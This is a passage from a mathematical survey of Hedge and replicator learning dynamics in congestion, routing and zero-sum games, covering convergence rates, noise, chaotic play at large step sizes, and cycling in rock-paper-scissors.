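With a finite number of players, Hedge tends to settle at a different kind of equilibrium, a strict one, where any player who switches alone does worse. Suppose three drivers share the two routes, and each makes up a third of the traffic. If two take route 1 and one takes route 2, all three lose 2/3. Either driver on route 1 would lose 4/3 by switching, and the driver on route 2 would lose 1, so this equilibrium is strict.

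There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver takes route 1 with probability 5/6 and has an expected loss of 8/9. If one driver becomes slightly more likely to take route 1, the other two expect more traffic there and become less likely to take it, which makes route 1 even better for the first. Any difference between the drivers therefore grows, whereas with a continuum of drivers the mixed state x = 2/3 is stable.

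Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) showed in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that Hedge leads to pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, in almost all congestion games with finitely many players. The result does not cover games whose equilibria are not isolated. Chen and Lu (2015) point out in *Playing Congestion Games with Bandit Feedbacks* that this result assumes all players know the cost functions.

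*Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (Cohen, Heliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) proves that if players using Hedge observe their expected losses exactly and start close enough to a strict equilibrium, their distance from it shrinks like exp(−a Σγ_t) for some a > 0. If the game has a single, globally strict equilibrium, the same holds from any starting point.

In the messaging game, the exponential arises because the logit of service A's share rises by about γ_t per round when nearly everyone uses A. The share on B therefore shrinks like exp(−Σγ_t), which means like 1/t with steps of 1/t, like e^(−2√t) with steps of 1/√t, and geometrically with a constant step.

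Strict equilibria also tolerate noise far better than mixed ones. Under Hedge, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes by exactly γ_t/ρ times the difference between their estimated losses, without the second-order term of the entropy inequality. Near a strict equilibrium, the true difference has a fixed sign and adds up in proportion to clock time, while the random errors partly cancel and add up more slowly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that, even with a constant step, play converges to the strict equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired if it starts close enough and the step is small enough. This also holds for players who see only their own losses, if their exploration shrinks like t^(−b) with b between 0 and 1/2.

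### Shared noise and private noise

In a continuum of players, the effect of noise depends on whether the players share it. An accident on a road or an error in a published travel time has the same effect on every driver who uses the information, so the whole population moves at random.

Suppose that in the two-route game, the published difference between the two losses has an independent random error each day, with standard deviation σ. Near the equilibrium, Hedge changes the deviation e = x − 2/3 to about

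(1 − γ/3) e + (γ/9) × (that day's error).

With a constant step, the two effects balance when the variance of e is about γσ²/54. For σ = 0.5, the share on route 1 typically differs from 2/3 by about 0.02 if γ = 0.1, and by about 0.007 if γ = 0.01. This error disappears only if the step shrinks over time.

In a simulation on the nine-link network, Krichene and Bayen add noise of this kind to the links. One population uses a step size of t^(−0.1) and the other ½t^(−0.5). After 100 rounds the first population's step size is 0.63 and the second's is 0.05, so the same noise shifts the first population much more.

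Private noise comes from each driver's random draw of a route or her errors in timing her trip. If this noise is independent across drivers, it averages out over a continuum, as before, and does not disturb the population state. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* when they treat a population's mean strategy as exact.

But private noise does make the drivers' strategies diverge. At the equilibrium of the two-route game, a driver who takes route 1 with probability 2/3 and sees only her own loss estimates a loss of 1 for route 1 when she takes it and 2 for route 2 when she takes that. The difference between the two estimates has mean zero and variance 2, so the variance of her logit grows by γ_t²/2 per round. With steps of 1/t, the rounds from the tenth onwards add only about 0.05 to this variance in total. With steps of 1/√t,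 the variance grows without limit, so drivers who start with the same strategy end up with very different ones, and their average does not follow the replicator equation.

### Players with different strategies

Let π_i be the strategy of player i, and suppose that every player follows the replicator equation for her own strategy, with the losses determined by the state x, the average of all the π_i. In the two-route game, averaging the players' equations gives

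dx/dt = (x(1 − x) − Var(π)) (ℓ_2(x) − ℓ_1(x))/ρ,

where Var(π) is the variance across players of their probabilities of taking route 1. If all players are alike, this is the replicator equation. Otherwise the population moves in the same direction but more slowly. In the earlier example where half of the drivers are certain to take each route, the variance is 1/4, which equals x(1 − x), so nothing moves.

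With more actions the direction may change as well, but V still falls. The same averaging gives

dV/dt = −(1/ρ) × the average over players of Var_i,

where Var_i is the variance of the losses under player i's own strategy. This is the earlier formula without the part of the variance that comes from differences between players' expected losses.

The entropy argument from monotone games also carries over. Let D̄ be the average of D(x*‖π_i) over all players. With the same steps for everyone, each player's inequality contains the loss of her own strategy, and these losses average to the mean loss of the population. Hence

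D̄_{t+1} ≤ D̄_t − (γ_t/ρ) g(x_t) + γ_t²/8,

with g as before. If the players see only their own losses and draw their actions independently, the last term becomes nγ_t²/2. To see why, note that the second-order term for one player is γ²/(2ρ²) times Σ_b π_b ℓ̂_b². In a continuum, averages over players equal expectations, and the expectation of π_b ℓ̂_b² is π_b × ℓ_b²/π_b = ℓ_b², which is at most ρ². The small probabilities that make a single player's estimates so erratic cancel.

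Either inequality implies convergence in congestion games if the steps have an infinite sum, their squares have a finite sum, and D̄ is finite at the start. In these games g(x_t) is at least V(x_t) − V*, so the sum of γ_t(V(x_t) − V*) is finite. No player's probability of any action changes by more than γ_t in a round, so V changes by at most Cγ_t for some constant C. Each rise of V from below V* + c to above V* + 2c therefore takes at least c/C units of clock time and adds at least c²/C to the sum. Only finitely many such rises can occur, so V(x_t) tends to V*.

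In a continuum, players who start with different probabilities converge to the set of equilibria, as do players who see only their own losses, even without exploration. Individual players' probabilities need not become the same. Under Hedge with full information, two drivers in the same population add the same amount to their logits every day, so the difference between their logits never changes.

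The argument also works when players use different step sizes, if player i's step is always θ_i times a common step. Dividing player i's entropy by θ_i before averaging restores the inequality, as long as the θ_i lie between two positive constants. This partly answers the question Krichene and colleagues posed at the end of their work. It does not cover steps that shrink at different powers of t, because the ratio between the players' steps then changes over time.

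Krichene and Bayen treat that case with stochastic mirror descent. In each round, population k minimises its estimated loss plus a penalty for moving away from its current strategy. In Hedge, this penalty is relative entropy, but each population may use its own penalty and its own step sizes, proportional to t^(−α_k). The estimated losses must be correct on average, given the past.

Dividing each population's distance from equilibrium by its own step now adds a new error term, because the divisor shrinks over time. This term can be controlled if the distance is bounded. Relative entropy is not bounded when an action that x* uses becomes rare, and Krichene develops a smoothed version in his thesis. A conference paper on this work, *Convergence of heterogeneous distributed learning in stochastic routing games* (2015), states that play converges to the set of equilibria with probability one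 if all players use the same sequence of steps, and gives the weaker result of convergence in expectation if their sequences differ.

Hu and colleagues consider players who differ only in their starting strategies and who use smooth regret matching. A player keeps the average R_a of her past regrets for not having played each action a, and plays a with probability proportional to exp(λR_a), for a fixed λ. Her own expected loss adds the same amount to every R_a and cancels from the probabilities, so this is Hedge with a learning rate proportional to 1/t. Players who face the same losses become alike, since the effect of their initial differences on average regret shrinks like 1/t. The paper proves that the variance of regrets within each population goes to zero, using equations for the mean and variance that drop the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion.

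Because the rate falls like 1/t, players who use this rule generally reach a logit equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Hu and colleagues, who use the more general term quantal response equilibrium, prove convergence for games on a network of populations, in which members of neighbouring populations meet in pairs. If the game is zero-sum after each population's payoffs are multiplied by a positive weight, play converges to the only quantal response equilibrium. If the game has a potential after such weighting, play converges to a connected set of these equilibria. Simulations of six types of games on three kinds of network agree with the theory, and suggest that when there are several equilibria, the initial differences can affect which one the players reach. These results don't cover traffic within a single population, because players in these games meet only members of other populations.

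### How long convergence takes

Krichene and Bayen point out that the argument with chain transitive sets gives no convergence rate. It identifies the states to which play can return infinitely often, but not when play starts to follow the replicator equation closely.

In the two-route game without noise, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium (the error) by about 1 − γ_t/3. With steps of c/(t + 1), the error therefore falls like t^(−c/3). For c = 1, reducing it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds. Starting from x = 0.1, the share on route 1 is still about 0.020 away from 2/3 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.004 away after a million. With steps of 1/√t, the error falls like exp(−(2/3)√t) and is about 0.001 after 100 rounds.

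Shared noise changes which steps are best. Let σ again be the standard deviation of the error in the difference between the losses. With steps of c/t and c above 3/2, the variance of e is eventually about

c²σ² / (27(2c − 3)t).

The typical error is smallest for c = 3, where it is σ/(3√t). Averaging t independent readings of the loss difference, which has slope 3, would locate the equilibrium with the same accuracy. If c is below 3/2, the error shrinks only like t^(−c/3). Choosing c well therefore requires knowing how steeply delays respond to traffic. Steps of 1/√t do not require this, but the typical error then shrinks only like 0.14σ t^(−1/4), which after 10,000 rounds is about four times as large as with the best c.

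General bounds differ in whether they cover the average over all rounds, the best round or the last one. Krichene and Bayen give the bounds below for mirror descent in congestion games with a continuum of players and noisy but unbiased losses. All of them hold in expectation.

| Steps | Quantity | Rounds covered | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| c/√t | V minus its minimum | average | 1/√t |
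| t^(−α), 0 < α < 1 | V minus its minimum | last | (log t)/t^(min(α, 1 − α)) |
| proportional to t^(−α), V strongly convex | distance D from the equilibrium | last | t^(−α) |
| t^(−α_k) for population k | V minus its minimum | last | t^(−min(smallest α_k, 1 − largest α_k)) |

For the last round, α = 1/2 is the best choice in the second row, and its bound is worse than the average's by only a logarithmic factor. Proofs of such last-round bounds also apply the regret bound to late stretches of play, with the state at the start of each stretch as the benchmark, which limits how much worse V can become by the end. The third row agrees with the two-route calculation, where the mean squared error was proportional to the step size.

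For the simulation with exponents 0.1 and 0.5, the bound in the last row shrinks only as t^(−0.1), because one population's step sizes shrink slowly. Halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if both populations used 0.5.

With finitely many players the potential is not convex in their mixed strategies, and the known bounds are far larger. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, study N players on m resources who each learn the cost of every resource they used. In a road network the number of routes can grow exponentially with m, and so does EXP3's regret bound. Their algorithm therefore tracks the probability of using each resource, which it keeps above a small minimum, and draws a route that matches these probabilities. Regret after T rounds is at most of order m²T^(4/5), whatever the other players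 do. If all players use the algorithm, the average over rounds of what they could gain by deviating falls below ε after a number of rounds of order

N^6.5 m^7/ε^5.

The paper follows common usage in calling this "best-iterate" convergence, but notes that the bound is on the average and implies that almost all rounds are close to equilibrium. It also says that no last-round convergence rates were known for such games unless play starts near an equilibrium. For ten players, ten resources and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 3 × 10^18, excluding its constant factor.

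*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) extends this to players who learn only the total cost of their route. The number of rounds is then of order N^13.5 m^9/ε^5 in the paper's main statement, though its comparison table has m^13 instead of m^9. The algorithm still has sublinear regret, of order m^2.8 T^(4/5), so a selfish player has a reason to use it.

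Chen and Lu take another approach to the same feedback. Each player keeps her strategy fixed for a block of rounds, estimates the cost of each route, and then updates. With N players each carrying 1/N of the traffic, the estimates have an error of order 1/N with high probability. The potential of the expected loads, which is convex, quickly comes close to its minimum and stays close in every later block. The guarantee therefore covers the last round, but for a fixed number of players it leaves a gap that does not vanish.

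In some potential games, Hedge takes exponentially long to get close to equilibrium. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study Hedge with a learning rate of t^(−α), where 0 ≤ α < 1 and α = 0 gives a constant rate. They construct two-player games with m actions per player in which Hedge takes at least 2^(Ω(m log m)) rounds to come within ε of equilibrium, where 1/ε is only polynomial in m. The Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to m log m.

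Accumulated losses cause the delay. If one action was better than another by 1 for a thousand rounds and then becomes worse by 1, a player who adds up losses needs another thousand rounds before she is indifferent. If play has to pass through m stages, and each takes as long as all the previous stages together, the total time doubles with every stage. The potential improves throughout if the learning rate is small enough, and the strategies soon change very little from round to round, although the players may still be far from equilibrium.

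Projected gradient descent, which moves the strategy directly against the current losses and then back to the nearest valid strategy, does not have this problem. When its movements are small, play is close to equilibrium, and this happens in at least one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any no-regret players reach an ε-equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds if they take turns and change strategy only when doing so improves their payoff by enough.

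## Steps that do not shrink: periodic and chaotic play

The proofs that Hedge converges in congestion games all need steps that eventually become small. Small steps keep play close to the replicator equation and make V fall, and steps that vanish also drive average regret to zero. With a constant step γ, the regret bound divided by the total weight tends to ργ/8 rather than zero. In the two-route game with γ = 7 this is 1.75 a day, and the largest possible loss is 2, so the bound rules out almost nothing. With steps this large, too many drivers can move to the faster route at once, which makes the other route faster, and then too many move back.

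### Where the equilibrium loses its stability

In the two-route game, one step of Hedge is, as before,

logit(x′) = logit(x) + γ(1 − 3x/2).

Suppose x differs from 2/3 by a small amount e. The slope of the logit at x is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 9/2 at x = 2/3, so the logit is off by 9e/2. The update subtracts 3γe/2 from it. Dividing by 9/2 to return to shares gives the factor already used for the speed of convergence:

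e′ = (1 − γ/3) e.

For γ below 3, the share approaches 2/3 from one side. Between 3 and 6, it jumps across 2/3 every round, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. Above 6, the overshoots grow, so play that starts near the equilibrium moves away from it. The earlier calculation showed that V falls in every round for steps below 16/3, which is close to the true limit of 6.

For any two routes whose delays are linear in traffic, Hedge lowers the logit by a(x − b), where b is the equilibrium share and a is proportional to the step. The same calculation gives a factor of 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is unstable when

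a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

The two-route game has b = 2/3 and a = 3γ/2, so the threshold is a = 9. The threshold is lowest, at a = 8, in games whose equilibrium splits traffic evenly.

This calculation covers only states near equilibrium, but Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that below the threshold, play converges from every state that uses both routes. They use a theorem of Singer on smooth maps of an interval, which implies that a stable equilibrium attracts at least one point where this map switches between rising and falling. They then extend the attraction to the interior of the interval.

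Just above the threshold, play settles into a two-day cycle. With γ = 6.1 the share on route 1 alternates between about 0.58 and 0.75, and with γ = 7 between 0.44 and 0.90.

### Two players and a cycle of length three

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that Hedge can cycle even in a very small congestion game. Two players choose between two identical roads. A player loses 1/2 if she has a road to herself and 1 if she shares it, and after each round she multiplies the probability of each road by e^(−10 × its expected loss). If both players start with the same probability x of taking road 1, their probabilities stay equal, and the logit of x falls by 10(x − 1/2) per round. This is the formula above with b = 1/2 and a = 10, which is just above the threshold of 8. From almost every common starting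 point, the players end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.145 and 0.855, so both favor one road and then the other.

In the second example, the roads differ and the step is larger, which gives a = 24 and b = 3/4. Three rounds move the probability x from 0.4 to a value below 0.4, and from 0.5 to a value above 0.5. By continuity, some starting point between 0.4 and 0.5 returns exactly to itself after three rounds.

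Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous map of an interval into itself has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length and is Li–Yorke chaotic. Two starting states form a scrambled pair if play from them comes arbitrarily close together infinitely often but also moves at least some fixed distance apart infinitely often. A map is Li–Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting states in which every pair is scrambled.

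Palaiopanos and his co-authors also found a close relative of Hedge that never does this. It multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × loss, whereas Hedge multiplies by (1 − ε)^loss. In every congestion game with finitely many players, the expected potential then falls in each round in which anyone's strategy changes. The players may use different constants ε, as long as all the factors stay positive. The proof uses an inequality of Baum and Eagon. If a polynomial has nonnegative coefficients, multiplying each probability by the corresponding partial derivative and rescaling increases the polynomial's value. The linear rule is this update applied to a constant minus the expected potential. If the rule's stationary points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

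### Routing games with a continuum of drivers

The two-player examples require both players to start with the same strategy. In a continuum of drivers with a common strategy, the same one-variable formula describes the whole game. Thiparat Chotibut, Fryderyk Falniowski, Michał Misiurewicz and Georgios Piliouras analysed it in *The route to chaos in routing games*. If the two routes are equally good (b = 1/2), play converges for a up to 8. For larger a, a single two-day cycle attracts all but countably many starting states. If the routes differ, chaos always appears once a is large enough.

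They treat a as a measure of traffic. If drivers react equally strongly to every minute of delay, doubling the traffic on linear roads doubles all the delays and therefore doubles a, while b stays the same. However weakly drivers react, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable. The same holds for any number of parallel routes, and with enough traffic play becomes chaotic in every case except two identical routes.

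In the two-route game, increasing the step has these effects:

| Step γ | Long-run play under Hedge |
|---|---|
| below 6 | equilibrium |
| 6 to about 8.4 | two-day cycle |
| above about 8.4 | the two-day cycle is unstable, and longer cycles appear |
| above about 12.4 | cycles of every length, with Li–Yorke chaos |

The last row can be checked by hand for γ = 13. From a starting share of 0.88, the next three shares are about 0.10, 0.9999 and 0.91. The share falls on the first step but is above its starting value after three steps, so a theorem of Li, Misiurewicz, Pianigiani and Yorke guarantees a cycle of length three.

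Typical play need not look random under Li–Yorke chaos, because the scrambled set can be uncountable and still have length zero. With γ = 12.5, the two-route game has a three-day cycle through about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.9998, and play that comes near this cycle settles into it. Chotibut and his co-authors found by simulation that two attracting cycles can also coexist, for example at b = 0.61, and the starting state then determines which one the drivers end up in.

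Play is also unpredictable in a second sense. Each day can be classified as roughly balanced, too crowded on route 1, or too crowded on route 2. In the chaotic range, the number of different n-day sequences of these labels that can occur grows exponentially with n. If play always converged, every sequence would end in an unbroken run of balanced days.

### The right average at a high cost

Even when play is chaotic, the average share on route 1 converges to its equilibrium value, 2/3. The share's logit rises only from shares below 2/3, by at most γ a day, and falls only from shares above 2/3, by at most γ/2 a day. Once the share has crossed 2/3, its logit therefore stays between log 2 − γ/2 and log 2 + γ, so its net change over any number of later days is at most 3γ/2. This change equals 3γ/2 times the sum of 2/3 − x_t over those days, so the sum lies between −1 and 1. Over T such days the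 average share is within 1/T of 2/3, whatever the step size.

The total delay does not average out in the same way. In this game it is 2V, or 2/3 + 3(x − 2/3)², so every departure from equilibrium adds to it. A driver who always took the same route would lose 2/3 a day on average, whichever route it was. The average regret is therefore three times the variance of the share.

| Step γ | Cycle | Average regret per day | Average loss compared with equilibrium |
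|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.44, 0.90 | 0.16 | 24% higher |
| 12.5 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.9998 | 0.48 | 72% higher |

In general, Chotibut and colleagues find that average total delay is 1 + Var/(b(1 − b)) times its equilibrium value, where b and Var are the mean and variance over time of the share of drivers on one road. Because the share lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most b(1 − b), so the ratio cannot exceed 2. With two identical roads, the ratio approaches 2 as traffic grows, because nearly all the drivers take the same road and switch together every day. Equilibrium in these games minimises total delay, so an analysis of equilibria alone would predict no excess delay.

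When delays grow like a higher power of traffic, the average share can differ from the equilibrium share. The average delays on the two routes still become equal, so a driver who compares long-run averages has no reason to prefer either route.

### Three rules with the same limit

The replicator equation is the limit of several rules as their steps shrink, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three of them at large steps. In their game, members of a large population meet in random pairs and choose A or B. A player gains α for playing A against B, β for playing B against A, and nothing if both make the same choice. If a share x of the population plays A, the average gains are α(1 − x) for A and βx for B, and the equilibrium share is p = α/(α + β). For α = 2 and β = 1, the difference between the gains equals the difference between the losses in the two-route game.

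In the first rule, types of animal compete, and each type's numbers grow by a factor of 1 + δ × gain, where δ is the time between generations. In the second, players imitate others they meet at random, which amounts to Euler's method for the replicator equation. The third is Hedge, which multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(δ × gain). In units where α + β = 1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Factor by which a small deviation from p changes | Behaviour at large δ |
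|---|---|---|
| Competition between types | 1/(1 + δp(1 − p)) | converges for every δ |
| Imitation | 1 − δp(1 − p) | converges, cycles or becomes chaotic, depending on p |
| Hedge | 1 − δp(1 − p) | two-round cycle if p = 1/2, otherwise chaos |

Competition never overshoots, because the ratio of its growth factors stays bounded however large the step δ is. In one generation the ratio of A to B is multiplied by (1 + δα(1 − x))/(1 + δβx). As δ grows, this factor tends to α(1 − x)/(βx), which takes the ratio from x/(1 − x) to its equilibrium value, α/β. Under Hedge, by contrast, the logarithm of the ratio changes in proportion to δ, without limit.

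The imitation step cannot exceed the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 − p)², because a larger step would push some shares outside the range from 0 to 1. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, this limit is below the stability threshold of 2/(p(1 − p)), so play converges for every possible step. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, large enough steps make the equilibrium repelling, and if p is between about 0.444 and 0.556, steps near the limit produce chaos. At p = 2/3, as in the two-route game, the limit and the threshold coincide at γ = 6.

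The imitation rule described earlier corresponds to γ = 1, which is safely stable. With a step near the threshold, drivers are several times as ready as under that rule to copy someone who is only slightly faster.

Imitation and Hedge lose stability at the same threshold but become chaotic under different conditions. For p = 0.45, the threshold is δ ≈ 8.08. The two-round cycle gives way to longer ones at δ ≈ 10.5 under imitation and δ ≈ 25 under Hedge, and cycles of length three appear at δ ≈ 12.5 and 55.5, respectively. For p = 2/3, Hedge has a cycle of length three from δ ≈ 18.7. Hedge thus becomes chaotic later when the options are nearly equal, while imitation becomes chaotic only in that case.

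Falniowski and Mertikopoulos print the threshold as 2/(αβ), which is correct only if α + β = 1, as their proof assumes. The general threshold is 2(α + β)/(αβ). With α = 2 and β = 1, the printed formula gives δ = 1, but the correct value is δ = 3, which corresponds to γ = 6 because δ = γ/ρ. A figure caption in the paper also gives the threshold for p = 0.45 as 22/9, or about 2.4, instead of 8.08.

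### Drivers who differ or adapt

Differences between drivers make the population adjust more slowly under Hedge, as they do under the replicator equation, which makes the equilibrium more stable. Let m be the average over drivers of π(1 − π), where π is a driver's probability of taking route 1. A small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − 3γm/2 at each step. If all drivers are alike, m = 2/9 and the stability threshold is γ = 6. If half the drivers always take route 1 and the others take it with probability 1/3, m = 1/9 and the threshold rises to 12.

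Differences in step size among drivers postpone instability but do not remove it. Chotibut and his co-authors simulated two groups of drivers with different constant steps and found complicated attractors, although the average share over all drivers still converged to equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bielawski and co-authors that chaos also arises when groups of drivers have uncoordinated steps and start from general conditions. They also find chaos under projected gradient descent with a step of 1 on two unequal links, so the problem is not specific to Hedge. A small enough step guarantees fast convergence, but that step must shrink as a power of the total traffic. Piliouras and colleagues argue that drivers who learn separately lack the coordination and the knowledge of the whole system needed to choose it.

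Drivers might instead adjust their steps to what they observe. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) study drivers on two linear routes who compare the routes' average past losses, weighted by step size. The drivers take larger steps to explore when the routes look alike and smaller ones when one looks clearly better. The steps stay between two positive bounds. If the steps are large enough, play is still Li–Yorke chaotic.

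The argument about averages explains why this adaptation fails. The weighted difference between the routes' losses is proportional to the total change in the logit divided by the number of rounds, so it tends to zero even when play is chaotic. The steps therefore settle at their largest value, which drivers use when they see no difference between the routes. Because the rule changes from round to round, the theorem about cycles of length three no longer applies. The proof instead matches starting states to infinite sequences of zeros and ones, so that scrambled sequences correspond to scrambled states.

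### How long erratic play can last

If the steps shrink to zero, they eventually fall below any threshold, so the convergence theorem for congestion games still holds. But the theorem does not bound how long the erratic phase lasts. In some other games, play can cycle forever even when the steps shrink to zero.

Suppose 300 times as many drivers use the two routes, so that the losses are 300x and 600(1 − x), and the drivers react to each unit of loss with strength 1/√t. Relative to the largest loss, the step is γ_t = 600/√t. Until about day 2,300, the step is in the range where cycles of every length exist, and the equilibrium is unstable until day 10,000. Doubling the traffic would make both periods four times as long.

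The usual remedy is to divide the losses by ρ, so that γ_t = 1/√t from the start. This works well in the two-route game for any number of drivers. Chotibut and his co-authors object that regret is then small only relative to the worst possible delay. In a large city, where the worst jam might take hundreds or thousands of hours to clear, they estimate that drivers would need something like hundreds of years to make up for the regret. This estimate rests on the general regret bound, and play in the two-route game settles much faster than that bound suggests. However, the worst delay in that game is only three times the equilibrium delay, and drivers must know the worst delay to rescale their losses.

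As practical evidence, Chotibut and his co-authors cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. Hedge and its bandit version EXP3 failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. With so few players and partial feedback, slow learning may explain these failures just as well as overshooting does, and Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan blamed EXP3's slow stabilisation. Chotibut and his co-authors also doubt that a step that shrinks forever is a realistic model of human learning, because people would eventually hardly react to anything. They consider a small constant step more plausible, in which case the threshold matters permanently.

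Growing traffic can have the same effect even if the drivers' reactions weaken over time. If each driver's reaction to a unit of loss shrinks like 1/√t while the number of drivers grows like √t (a hundredfold by day 10,000), the two changes cancel and play can remain in the chaotic range forever. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed largest loss ρ, and here losses grow without limit.

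## Cycling games and the theorems that rule out a general result

Hedge converges in congestion games when its step size is small enough, but in rock-paper-scissors it keeps circling the equilibrium at any step size. Another learning rule might do better in that game, but two theorems, published in 2003 and 2023, show that no rule in certain large classes converges to equilibrium in every game.

### Closed orbits in rock-paper-scissors

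Suppose the members of a large population meet at random in pairs to play rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and 2 for a defeat. If the shares of the three actions are x_R, x_P and x_S, the expected losses are

ℓ_R = x_R + 2x_P, ℓ_P = x_P + 2x_S, ℓ_S = x_S + 2x_R.

The losses of the two players in a pair always add up to 2, so the average loss is 1 in every state. The only equilibrium, x*, has a third of the population on each action. The expected losses of the three actions always add up to 3, so a player who draws her action from x* also loses 1 on average. So g(x), the average loss minus the loss of a player who draws from x*, is zero everywhere, and the game is monotone but not strictly monotone.

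Along the replicator equation, the relative entropy D(x*‖x) changes at the rate −g(x)/ρ, so here it never changes. For this equilibrium

D(x*‖x) = −log 3 − (1/3) log(x_R x_P x_S),

which means that the product of the three shares stays constant and every solution runs round a closed curve. If half the population starts on rock and a quarter on each of the other actions, every share swings between 0.19 and 0.5 for ever. Paper gains while rock is common, then scissors gain on paper, and then rock on scissors. A lap close to the equilibrium takes about 21.8 units of time.

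### Why smaller steps do not help

Hedge moves away from the equilibrium. The logarithmic form of its update gives

D(x*‖x′) − D(x*‖x) = (γ/ρ)(ℓ̄(x) − ℓ̃),

where x′ is the next state and ℓ̃ is the soft average of the losses. By Jensen's inequality the soft average never exceeds ℓ̄(x), and it equals ℓ̄(x) only if all actions in use have the same loss. When every action is in use, that happens only at x*. Every other step therefore raises D, whatever its size.

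Near the equilibrium, one step multiplies D by about 1 + γ²/12. What happens in the long run depends on the sum of the squared steps:

| Steps | Relative entropy D | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|
| constant | grows without limit | approaches the boundary |
| 1/√t | grows without limit, like t^(1/12) near x* | approaches the boundary |
| 1/t | rises by about 14% in total from a start near x* | circles for ever on one closed curve |

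If the squared step sizes have an infinite sum, D cannot level off at a finite value, because the state would then stay in a region where each step adds at least a fixed multiple of γ². If the sum is finite, D rises by a finite amount, and play approaches the closed curve corresponding to D's final value. With steps of 1/√t, D grows very slowly, doubling only when the number of rounds grows about 4,000-fold.

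Hedge behaves differently in this game when it multiplies all past losses by one falling rate. If that rate is 1/√t, the pull towards equal shares outweighs the outward drift, and D shrinks like t^(−11/12) near the equilibrium.

Hedge with vanishing steps still follows the replicator equation, so the limit set theorem applies. But it rules out no population state here, because the whole triangle of states is internally chain transitive. Arbitrarily small jumps between neighbouring closed curves lead from the centre to the boundary and back.

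### Averages still converge

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of rock's share changes at the rate (1 − ℓ_R)/2 = (x_S − x_P)/2. It returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so scissors and paper have the same average share over the cycle. The same holds for the other pairs, so each action's average share is 1/3.

Symmetric zero-sum games are monotone, so low regret is enough to make the time averages of play approach equilibrium, even when the orbits are not periodic. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves this directly for the replicator equation, using the fact that the relative entropy from any state is nonnegative.

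Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat gave a deeper reason in 2009. Let X(t) be the time average of a replicator solution that starts from equal shares. Because the losses are linear, the solution satisfies

x_a(t) ∝ exp(−t ℓ_a(X(t))/ρ).

As t grows, the exponential puts nearly all the weight on actions with the smallest loss against the average X, so x(t) is almost a best response to X. The average moves towards x(t) at the rate (x − X)/t, so if we measure time by log t, X follows the best-response inclusion that describes fictitious play. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) uses this link to explain why averages in two-player games end up in the same set as best-response play, which in zero-sum games is the set of equilibria.

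### Recurrence in zero-sum games

Cycling is not peculiar to one population. In matching pennies, player 1 wants to show the same side of a coin as player 2, who wants to show a different one. Let p and q be their probabilities of heads, and let a player lose 1 when she fails and 0 when she succeeds. The replicator equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1), dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(2p − 1),

and the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is constant along them. Play circles the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2.

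With more actions, the orbits need not close. Piliouras and Shamma proved in 2014 that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every solution of the replicator equation still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras extended this in 2018 to the continuous-time versions of a large family of no-regret rules.

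The proof describes each player by the differences between her actions' accumulated losses. These differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the flow preserves volume in these coordinates. The sum of the two players' relative entropies from the equilibrium is constant, which confines each solution to a bounded region. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then applies, because the later images of a small ball all have the same volume and cannot all be disjoint within a bounded region, so some of the ball must return to it.

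Discrete steps again push play outwards. The soft-average argument applies to the sum of the two entropies, so Hedge with equal steps for both players leaves the neighbourhood of any such equilibrium, as Bailey and Piliouras showed in 2018. This does not affect the time averages. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) collects results in which time averages converge while day-to-day play is periodic, recurrent or chaotic.

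### Players who know only their own losses

Failure to converge is not limited to rules that react to current losses as simply as Hedge and the replicator equation do. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) restrict only the information that players use, not how they react to it. They call a rule uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and on her own loss function, but not on the other players' loss functions. Hedge, the replicator equation, best responses and Brown and von Neumann's rule are all uncoupled. The differential equation dx/dt = x* − x, which moves straight toward the equilibrium x*, is not uncoupled, because each player needs all the loss functions to compute x*.

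Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns games with exactly one Nash equilibrium, which ought to be the easiest case. The rule must be a differential equation whose right-hand side is continuously differentiable, and the matrix of its partial derivatives at the equilibrium must have only eigenvalues with negative real parts, the usual condition for nearby solutions to converge exponentially fast. They exhibit a game for which every uncoupled rule of this kind fails to converge to equilibrium in at least one game in each neighbourhood of it.

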